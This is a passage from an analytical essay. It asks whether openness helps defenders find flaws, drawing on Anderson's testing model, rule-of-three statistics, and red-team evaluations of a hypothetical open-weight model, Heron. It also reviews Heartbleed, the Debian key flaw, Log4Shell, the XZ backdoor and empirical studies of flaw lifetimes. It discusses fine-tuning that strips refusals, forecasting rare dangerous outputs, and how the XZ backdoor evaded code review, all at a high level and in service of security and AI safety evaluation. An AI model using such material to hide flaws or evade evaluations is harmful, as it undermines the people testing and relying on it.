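Now suppose that people without the source code find every bug λ times harder to trigger. If the testers had full access and only the attackers lack it, the attackers meet a failure rate of

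(1/λ) × *K*/*t* = *K*/(λ*t*).

If the testers also lacked access throughout, *t* hours of their work removed only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours with full access. The attackers then meet

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*.

The two λs cancel. Attackers need longer to find any particular bug, but the testers have left more bugs for them to find.

The result requires enough bugs for statistics to work. The bugs must also be independent, testers must find them at random, and someone must fix each one as soon as it turns up. Anderson compares the theorem to one in economics, which shows that under ideal conditions different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem helps economists identify which conditions cause the differences. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, similarly conclude that whether open or closed systems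 are safer may be an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how closely a given system fits the model.

### The cost of catching up after release

The theorem describes the long run, but a developer who tests a system privately and then releases it starts from a less favourable position. Suppose the developer has tested a program for 10,000 hours with full access and λ is 5, the top of the 3 to 5 range Anderson cites for mature systems. The last column of the table uses a *K* of 10 for illustration.

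| Situation | Failure rate for attackers | Average search per flaw if *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, after the developer's 10,000 hours | *K*/50,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Just released | *K*/10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Released, after 40,000 more hours of testing and repair | *K*/50,000 | 5,000 hours |

Releasing the system immediately makes attackers' search for flaws five times faster. To slow the search to its original speed, outsiders must add 40,000 hours of testing, about a year's work for twenty full-time testers. Their testing must be as effective as the developer's, and someone must fix the flaws they find.

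The closed program would probably also receive more testing in the meantime. If outsiders spend *T* hours testing it without access, their work equals *T*/5 hours of full-access testing, and attackers encounter a failure rate of *K*/(50,000 + *T*). If they spend the same time on the open version, the rate is *K*/(10,000 + *T*). After a million hours the two rates differ by only 4%, as the theorem predicts. But to become safer than the closed version, the open version needs at least 40,000 more hours of outside testing.

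### Flaws that nobody can repair everywhere

Open-weight models most clearly violate the assumption that each bug is fixed as soon as it is found. In the equations, testing makes a system safer only because each discovery removes a bug. When outsiders find a dangerous flaw in Heron, the imaginary open-weight model, the copies that people have already downloaded still contain it. On those copies, the attackers' failure rate stays at *K*/10,000 however many hours outsiders spend testing. If the outsiders publish the flaw, attackers no longer have to search for it.

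Repairs are also slow in ordinary software. Anderson mentions a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, and many customers put off installing updates because an update can break a critical system. But the people who run ordinary software are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to install the repair eventually. When someone misuses a model, the attacker runs it and will prefer the flawed version. The theorem fits better when the flaw harms the model's users, for example by making it write insecure code, because those users want the corrected version.

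Even when a flaw can be repaired, the value of the repair depends on how many other flaws remain. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if software has a great many independent flaws, fixing one hardly slows attackers down, while announcing it exposes everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. Anderson and Moore cite later work on the FreeBSD operating system, which found that people tended to rediscover the same flaws and that the number of new ones declined over six years. This suggests that finding and disclosing flaws can improve security in the long run, at least when users can install the fixes.

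Outside testing of an open-weight model is useful even when nobody can repair the released copies, because people learn more about the model's risks. If testers learn that Heron can break into a certain kind of hospital system, hospitals can strengthen those systems and the developer can avoid the same problem in its next model.

### Advantages for attackers and defenders

Anderson lists many other ways real systems depart from the model, some of which favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers *K*. Users of open software may be more willing to report problems, and better at it. When Anderson wrote, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, yet people were reporting about fifty security flaws a year in each. Anderson inferred that better code or more effective testing was making up for Linux having fewer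 users.

Testers' skill and motivation can matter more than the hours they spend. Evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the rivals and ambitious research students who attack a product after its release. When the broadcaster Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. A determined attacker may therefore need far fewer hours to find the flaws that a developer finds in 10,000 hours of routine testing.

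Attackers also benefit when a system has many rare flaws. In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 0.1%.

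Flaws are not always independent. The processors that protect bank card PINs were in use for many years with little outside scrutiny. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Open-weight models have a similar weakness, since fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can enable several kinds of misuse at once.

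### What a clean test result shows

Testers often find nothing, and a simple calculation shows how much they can conclude from that. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each random test, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, 3/*n* is an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

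Suppose Heron passes a million random tests without a dangerous answer. The upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers is then three per million uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the result is compatible with up to 300 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be zero, but lowering the limit to one a day would take about 300 million tests without a dangerous answer.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses. Its results depend on whether testers count every failure to refuse or only harmful answers. Nobody knows how many times an open-weight model is used. An upper bound on the number of failures also doesn't show how much damage they would do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) stresses that a clean record puts an upper bound on the risk from an AI agent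 only when combined with a model of how much damage failures do.

Tests of AI models usually use far fewer than a million prompts. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520, so a perfect score puts an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of requests or to 0.5%. After 520 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%.

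Small benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 tests without a failure cannot halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one when that rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur does not claim that help with any particular weapon is this rare, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

Testers can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability *p* that each of several hundred prompts would produce a given dangerous output, even if the model normally refused. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

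log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*.

*Q*(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are estimated from the data. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. In a test on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

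Openness helps here because anyone with the weights can calculate the probability of a particular output directly, while the provider of a closed model may not reveal it. But the method assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The rule of three depends on similar assumptions, so a million ordinary conversations provide little evidence about what a determined attacker could get Heron to produce.

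### Why skilled testers find more

Suppose one random prompt in a billion would make Heron produce working attack code. A million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no such prompt, and at a million tests a day, finding the first one would take nearly three years on average. A security specialist might instead give Heron hacking tools and a program with a known vulnerability, and ask it to break in. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the specialist would probably see a successful break-in within a few days.

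Kaur measures the value of a search by how much its likely results differ between risky and acceptable models. Suppose an expert team would find harmful behaviour in 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. If a risky model responded harmfully to 0.1% of the prompts on a fixed list and an acceptable model to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence. These figures are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires models whose flaws the experimenters already know.

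A high success rate at making risky models misbehave is informative only if the team succeeds less often with acceptable ones. If it succeeded with 90% of both, a failed attempt would not help show which kind it had tested. If the rates were 90% for risky models and 85% for acceptable ones, even five searches that found no misbehavior would provide less evidence than one such search by the more discriminating team.

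According to Coding Horror's *Revisiting The Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*, Glass's list of fallacies includes both Linus's law and the idea that random inputs are a good way to optimise testing. Raymond, by contrast, argues that complex bugs have symptoms that vary from one computer to another. Many people searching for them at once may do better than a few experts, because skill cannot guarantee that an expert starts in the right place.

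Raymond's argument applies mainly to tracing the cause of a symptom that someone has already noticed. A dangerous ability may produce no symptoms until someone deliberately tries to use it. Experts are therefore especially important for the initial search, but different experts will look in different places. Anderson writes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, and then a second person can quickly find several bugs.

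### Leaving the work to others

Once a tester publishes a flaw, everyone can use the information, including people who did no testing, whom economists call free riders. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyses a system whose reliability depends on the total effort of its users, each of whom considers only their own costs and benefits. Only the user with the most to gain per unit of cost does any work. If all the users are alike, adding more does not increase the total effort, even though more people would benefit from it.

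Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and a hidden flaw would cost each of them $200,000 unless someone finds it in time. Testing costs $100 an hour. With black-box access, the probability of finding the flaw in *x* hours of testing is 1 − e^(−*x*/1,000). White-box access makes each hour five times as productive.

| Access | Hours that self-interested companies spend in total | Chance of finding the flaw | Hours that would be best for all 1,000 | Chance of finding the flaw |
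|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 693 | 50% | 7,601 | 99.95% |
| White-box | 461 | 90% | 1,842 | 99.99% |

A company stops testing when another hour would save it less than $100, even though that hour would also benefit 999 other companies. In this example, white-box access raises the chance of finding the flaw from 50% to 90% with less work. If the flaw would cost each company only $50,000, no company would find it worthwhile to test the model with black-box access, but one would with white-box access. Because of free riding, even white-box testing leaves a 10% chance of missing the original $200,000 flaw, when an extra $138 from each company would almost eliminate that chance.

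Real communities can do better than this. Anderson cites the argument that a large enough group may include somebody willing to do almost any task for little reward, and some researchers look for flaws for recognition. Users also differ, so a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom testing is unusually easy or valuable.

Users have less incentive to test for flaws that harm others. If criminals use Heron to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the loss even if it has never used the model. Companies that use Heron for office work lose nothing, so they have little reason to test for this danger. Varian shows that when reliability depends on total effort, a fine can correct the incentives if it equals the cost to everyone else and falls on whoever can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply. For an open-weight model, that may well be the developer, who can still change the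 weights before release.

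## Security failures in widely used open software

Some of the most serious security flaws of the past twenty years were in publicly readable source code that companies and governments worldwide relied on. These programs were easier to inspect than an AI model's weights, but people still missed the flaws because nobody read the relevant code closely, those who did lacked the knowledge to see the problem, or the software that ran differed from the code they could read.

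Every program in this table had public source code except Windows DNS Server, a closed Microsoft product included for comparison.

| Flaw | Software | How long it stood | Who found it | Why it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's weak keys | Debian's modified copy of OpenSSL | 20 months, to May 2008 | A developer who needed many prime numbers | People discussed the change without understanding it |
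| Heartbleed | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | 25 months, to April 2014 | A Google engineer and a Finnish testing company | Few people read the code closely, and tools missed it |
| SIGRed | Windows DNS Server | 17 years, to July 2020 | A researcher at the security company Check Point | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Log4Shell | Log4j, which keeps records of what programs do | 8 years, to December 2021 | A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud | Nobody connected a known danger with this feature |
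| XZ backdoor | XZ Utils, which compresses files | 5 weeks, to March 2024 | A database developer who noticed slow logins | The released package differed from the visible code |
| RediShell | Redis, a database | 13 years, to October 2025 | Researchers entering a hacking contest | Unclear |

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library of ready-made code that other programs can use. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The version of OpenSSL that the project released in March 2012 did not check the stated length against the real one. If the sender overstated the length, the reply also contained whatever came next in the other computer's memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. This could include passwords or the secret keys that protect a website's traffic.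 According to *The Heartbleed Bug*, a site that the Finnish company Codenomicon set up to explain the flaw, an attack left nothing abnormal in the logs.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable to Heartbleed, including at least 44 of the top 100. The figure of about two-thirds often given in press reports was the combined market share of two web servers that can use OpenSSL, and some of their operators may have run older, safe versions of OpenSSL. Netcraft found the heartbeat feature switched on at 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its web survey.

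Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the Heartbleed flaw on 21 March 2014. *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) quotes him on the "laborious auditing" of going through the encryption code line by line. He began the review because others had recently found flaws in similar software, including Apple's. He received a $15,000 reward, according to LinuxSecurity's *why a hacker got paid for finding the heartbleed bug*, and donated it to a press-freedom organisation.

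Engineers at Codenomicon independently found the same flaw on 2 April, while improving an automated testing tool. Nobody had reported it for two years, and then two groups found it within two weeks of each other. Mehta thought this was because encryption had become more important and people were scrutinising it more closely.

Accounts differ on how closely people had examined OpenSSL before the Heartbleed bug was found. Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) says that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and "no one took the time to review the code after its release". Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote in an essay carried by Zeus News that the programmer of the heartbeat code had also co-written its specification, that the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code, and that academic researchers had studied OpenSSL for years and published papers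 on its flaws. Any of them would have gained a reputation by finding this one. Both accounts can be right, because The Register (2014) counted 429,699 lines of code in OpenSSL, and people who studied the library may never have read the few faulty lines carefully. Eric Raymond, who formulated Linus's law, said "there weren't any eyeballs" in this case.

Automated tools did not make up for the lack of people reading the code. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) found that none of the widely used commercial programs that scan source code for errors would have caught the flaw in their normal configurations, because OpenSSL passed data through too many layers for them to follow. One vendor's tool did find it after staff switched on a slower analysis for the right section of the code, but Wheeler does not count this because they already knew where to look. CQual++, a little-known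 open-source tool, could also find the flaw, but the person who reported this ran it only after the disclosure and described it as "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

Ordinary testing was also unlikely to catch Heartbleed. Developers mostly check that correct input produces correct output, but triggering Heartbleed required a message that misstated its own length. Some teams also measure how much of their code the tests run, but even 100% coverage would not have revealed the flaw, because it was a missing check and coverage measures only code that exists.

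### Who paid for OpenSSL

OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, which ACM Queue estimated would pay for roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time. The programmer would have to read six lines a second to finish the whole library in that time.

But donations were only a small part of the income. Marquess's foundation also sold support contracts and programming work at $250 an hour, and took in less than $1 million a year. Customers mostly paid for things like new features, and very few contracts covered code review or security. The project was short of people who could do the work, as well as money. At the time of the disclosure, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Stephen Henson was the only team member without another full-time job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six such people.

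In the week after the disclosure, roughly 200 people donated a total of about $9,000. Marquess thanked them and wrote that the companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL should be paying instead. These organizations were free riders of the kind Varian's model predicts.

On 24 April 2014, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected open-source projects. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The founding members were mainly companies where the foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, knew someone to call. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and it also funded other projects, such as software that synchronizes computers' clocks. ACM Queue objected at the time that paying for OpenSSL did not solve the wider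 problem. The Open Source Security Foundation has since taken over the initiative's work.

### Debian's predictable keys

Another flaw in OpenSSL came to light six years before Heartbleed. In this case, people had publicly discussed the change that caused the flaw before anyone made it. Debian is a Linux-based operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of open-source programs, some of which they modify. In 2006, a Debian maintainer wanted to silence warnings from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. The maintainer traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines in OpenSSL's random number generator. One could be removed safely, but the other fed in almost all the unpredictable data that made the generator secure.

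*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the exchange that followed on OpenSSL's public mailing list. The maintainer admitted to having no idea what effect removing the lines would have and asked for opinions. Someone who appears to have been an OpenSSL developer answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them," and the maintainer removed both lines.

Microsoft's *More proof that crypto should be left to the experts* quotes the OpenSSL team as saying, after the flaw became public, that if Debian had submitted the change, they "would have fallen about laughing" and explained what a terrible idea it was. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reply on the mailing list, although Cox accepts that the reply could have referred to a temporary change for debugging. Cox thinks the developer probably answered without opening the code, and that a proper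 review comparing the old and new versions would probably have caught the mistake.

With the second line gone, almost nothing still varied except the process ID, a number the computer gives each running program. It had 32,767 possible values, so an affected machine could produce only 32,767 different login keys of a given type and size. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, counts 294,912 keys for each key size across all types of machine, still few enough for an attacker to calculate them all in advance.

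The flaw was also unusually hard to notice. Each machine's output still looked random, and the problem showed only when separate runs produced the same result, so Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have exposed it. The small variation added by the process ID helped to hide the flaw. Without it, the generator would have been completely predictable, and Cox thinks somebody would have noticed much sooner.

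In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a former system administrator in Reno, Nevada, recalls finding in 2007 that more than half of the company's new Debian servers had the same key. The administrator tried to reproduce the problem on test machines but failed, because every extra command typed changed the next process ID and therefore the key. The administrator replaced the duplicate keys and moved on without reporting anything. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, identified the OpenSSL flaw in 2008. According to comments on Cox's post, Bello found it by accident when a project that needed many prime numbers kept producing duplicates.

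Other people had the knowledge that those on the mailing list lacked. A programmer who commented on *The Debian OpenSSL Bug*, by the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, had met the same Valgrind warning in about 2003, checked what the code did and realised that the lines had to stay. Princeton CITP suggests that so much public discussion created noise, and that the people who would have spotted the error at once were not following the mailing list thread.

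### Log4Shell

Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to log events such as logins and errors. From 2013, it treated certain text in log entries as instructions to look something up, including on other computers. Programs often log text from strangers, such as usernames, so a stranger could send text that made a server fetch code from elsewhere and run it.

The lookup feature worked as its developers intended, unlike the heartbeat feature, which contained a programming mistake. The danger came from combining the lookup feature with untrusted text and another part of Java, so a reviewer who checked whether each part worked could have found nothing wrong.

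Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud discovered the Log4j flaw, according to the advisory that Openwall (2021) reproduces. Alibaba Cloud says its team told the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh had presented attacks on the same Java lookup system at the Black Hat security conference in 2016, but nobody reported the connection with Log4j for another five years. After the disclosure, security researchers examined the library closely and found more flaws. "We'd have loved having them look at the project before," a member of the Log4j team said in The Record's *the apache log4j team talks about the log4shell patching process*.

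The Record reported that the Chinese government suspended Alibaba from a cybersecurity platform because the company had told Apache about its discovery before telling China's security agencies.

The Log4j library sat inside other products, so many organisations did not know they were running it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the US government's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022) found that a flaw in Log4j affected virtually every networked organisation. The review also found that nobody had a list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it. Anyone could read Log4j's source code, but they could not learn from it where the library was running. Lanterman (2022) quotes a person who told the board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend", because they were trying to patch millions of servers.

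### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in nearly every Linux distribution. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Meanwhile, other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over some of the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions.

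In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. Most of the backdoor was in the project's public code repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the software. These files did nothing until a script unpacked them and built them into the program. That script was only in the release package, which Linux distributions download to make their own copies, so someone could have read all the source code in the repository without finding the instructions that activated the backdoor. An extra file in the package was not suspicious in itself, since release packages often contain automatically generated files that are not in the repository.

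The service that handles remote logins on some Linux distributions loads part of XZ. The backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on those machines. Outsiders could not scan the internet for it, as they had for Heartbleed, because it responded only to people with the key.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was measuring small changes in a database's speed when he noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd warnings a few weeks earlier from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings Debian's maintainer had wanted to silence in 2006. Freund traced both problems to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. He was not a security researcher, but he was very good at measuring performance, and few people would have pursued a half-second delay. By then, the affected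 versions had mostly reached only the test editions of Linux distributions.

### Old flaws in open and closed code

Many websites use the Redis database for quick access to frequently needed data. In October 2025, its developers fixed a 13-year-old flaw that allowed anyone who could run scripts on the database to take over the server. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found the flaw for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest held in Berlin that May, and won $40,000. Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers reachable from the internet, some 60,000 of which did not require a password. During 2026, AI systems have found more flaws this old in open software.

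Flaws in closed software can go unnoticed for at least as long. Windows DNS Server translates website names into numerical addresses, and many company networks depend on it. In 2020 Check Point found a flaw in every version since 2003 that could let an attacker take control of the server. An attack using it could spread from one server to the next without any human action. Microsoft gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. Check Point found it without Microsoft's source code, whereas nobody reported the Redis flaw for 13 years even though the code was public.

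Outsiders know far less about what went wrong at Microsoft than about the error at Debian, where they can read the emails. A commenter on Cox's post had worked at companies that handed ageing products to recent graduates who had never met the original programmers. The commenter wrote that this occasionally led to disasters, but that they were much less visible than those in open-source software.

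### Repair after discovery

Openness was more useful once somebody had found a flaw. Google fixed its own copies of OpenSSL on the day Mehta discovered Heartbleed, eleven days before it told the OpenSSL team. A customer of a closed product would normally have to wait for the vendor to fix it. The official fix took a few lines of code. Within a day of the disclosure, an independent researcher had scanned the 10,000 most popular websites, and the operators of all but five of the top 100 had installed the fix.

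Attackers also moved quickly. Durumeric and colleagues saw no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before its disclosure in recorded internet traffic from four sites, though this cannot rule out a few targeted attacks. Attempts began less than 24 hours after the disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. Wheeler mentions a breach at an American hospital company that began with Heartbleed and compromised the data of about 4.5 million patients.

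Less prominent sites were slower to patch. Almost two months after the disclosure, 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching also did not protect a site if an attacker had already copied its secret key. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Durumeric and colleagues then wrote to the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers in two waves, so that they could compare operators who had been notified with those who had not. The messages increased patching by 47%.

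Their scanner had a flaw that made it record a server as safe instead of unknown when a test timed out, so it missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

Debian's flaw took longer to clear up because people had to replace every key made on an affected machine, including keys since moved to other computers. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) checked more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of these still had them. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the announcement. According to Heninger, 31,111 computers were still using weak keys for remote logins in 2013.

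The public record also helped people work out what had happened. Princeton CITP concluded from Debian's records that the change was an engineering error and not sabotage. Volunteers investigating XZ compared the release package with the repository and reviewed years of Jia Tan's contributions. Within days they had explained much of how the backdoor worked, and distributions had reverted to older versions.

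### What famous cases leave out

People remember these flaws because they were disasters, so we cannot use them to estimate how often openness fails. Mistakes that reviewers catch before release rarely make the news. We also cannot tell from the XZ case how many similar backdoors remain unnoticed, if any. The difference between Heartbleed's 25 months and the Windows flaw's 17 years is not evidence that open code is safer, since the Windows flaw is in the table because it lasted so long.

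Marquess thought that OpenSSL had an excellent record for such widely used software, and that the real mystery was why something like Heartbleed had not happened more often. Durumeric and colleagues counted six earlier flaws in 13 years that let attackers run their own code and eight that leaked information. A count for a whole project is better evidence than a single disaster, but it includes only the flaws that somebody found. To learn whether openness helps people find flaws sooner, researchers need large samples of flaws from both open and closed software, the dates each flaw appeared and was found, and some measure of how hard people were looking.

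## Measurements of how flaws in open code are found

Open-source projects keep old versions of their code, so researchers can trace a flaw back to the change that introduced it and work out how long it went unnoticed. Since the mid-2000s they have done this for thousands of flaws.

### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter asked whether its code was improving with age. They started with version 2.3, from May 1998, and used five public sources to list the vulnerabilities reported by November 2005. They then searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each first appeared.

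The study counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the code in May 1998. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of these older flaws. The true figure is probably higher, since some flaws were presumably still undiscovered when the study ended. Reports of the older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

This decline contradicted Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which had found no convincing decline in three of four operating systems, two of them closed. Rescorla could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter replied that the database Rescorla used did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code.

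They also tried seven statistical models of how failures become rarer as people remove faults, and only one fitted. In that model, people reported an older flaw about every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end. The reporting rate took nearly seven years to halve and would take about another thirteen to halve again. In the long run, it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, as in Anderson's theory of testing. By the model's estimate, people had found about two-thirds of the older flaws by 2005.

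Fewer vulnerability reports might mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter could not determine which, because the reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how skilled they were. The second possibility should be taken seriously because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla's software and in Apache Tomcat, a program for running web applications, rose and fell with the number of people making them.

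In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

### How long flaws last in eleven projects

Tracing flaws by hand is slow, so Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, automated the work for 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. For each vulnerability, their program looked up when the affected lines and their neighbours were last changed before the repair, then averaged those dates to estimate when the flaw appeared.

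They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin people had already established. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so they reported only averages over at least 20 flaws.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | The code behind Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
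| Firefox | Mozilla's web browser | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | The core of an operating system | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | A library that encrypts web traffic | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| PHP | A programming language for websites | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Tcpdump | A tool that records network traffic | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All eleven projects | | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

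Heartbleed lasted 25 months, which is short for an OpenSSL flaw. Anyone could read the code of all these projects, but flaws in Tcpdump lasted four times as long on average as flaws in Chromium. Flaw lifetimes also depend on the age of a project's code, so this difference can't be attributed to better review alone.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a flaw lasts more than *t* years is about

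e^(−*t*/4.1),

which gives 9% for ten years. In an exponential distribution, age makes no difference to how soon discovery comes. A flaw that has already survived for five years will last another 4.1 years on average, the same as a new one.

By contrast, Anderson's model implies that if testers find the easy flaws first, the remaining flaws should be harder to find and old flaws should last even longer. Search methods may have improved fast enough to make up for the greater difficulty. Many of the hardest flaws may also be missing from the data because nobody has found them yet.

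The average age of repaired flaws rose by about 43 days a year, but the shape of the age distribution did not change. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. If developers had been introducing fewer flaws and clearing a backlog of old ones, the shape should have changed. Vulnerable code does not last as long as ordinary code in the same project, which the researchers see as one sign that searching works.

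The study covers only open projects, so it cannot show what difference openness makes. *Is open source security a myth* compared published vulnerabilities in open and closed software and found no significant difference in how they were disclosed or how vendors patched them. That comparison, too, leaves out undisclosed flaws.

### More developers and more reviewers

If Linus's law holds for security, we might expect code that many people work on to have fewer vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2008), in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, used the Linux kernel's change records to build measures of who had worked on each file and how those developers were connected through shared work. Meneely and Williams (2009) then compared these measures with the known vulnerabilities in the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4.

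Files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable. Files with nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files with fewer. The follow-up, *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software*, added the PHP language and Wireshark, a network analysis tool. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

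These figures do not show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. A large, central kernel file needs more changes than a small one, so more developers work on it and each has more chances to make a mistake. Security researchers may also search it more thoroughly. In addition, the figures count people who changed the code, while Linus's law is mostly about people who check it.

In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, where developers examine each other's changes before accepting them. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

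Reviewers may miss vulnerabilities because they are looking for something else. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review. Most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on. A file can therefore pass several reviews without anyone considering how an attacker might use it.

### Thirty reviewers and seven known flaws

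Historical records cannot show how many flaws a reviewer missed, because nobody knows how many there were. An experiment can give a better estimate by using a program with flaws the researchers already know about. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small content management system, a program for running a website. The researchers knew of seven vulnerabilities in it, all of well-known kinds, such as one that lets a visitor run unauthorized commands on the site's database.

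None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities. Most were not very effective, and their effectiveness varied widely. Neither experience nor education predicted how well they did. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a project that hired the reviewers who find the most vulnerabilities would also have to spend more time checking their reports.

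If each reviewer had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing each flaw, a project would need about a dozen reviewers for a 95% chance of finding all seven.

All 30 people in the experiment had complete access to a small program, but years of experience did not predict who found its flaws. This suggests that access to code and general experience are not enough to find its flaws reliably. The experiment is weaker evidence about the best security researchers, who may have skills that years of programming do not measure. The Chromium results suggest that specific experience with vulnerabilities is what helps. Evaluators of open-weight models may similarly need practice at finding dangerous behaviour, which general experience with AI does not guarantee.

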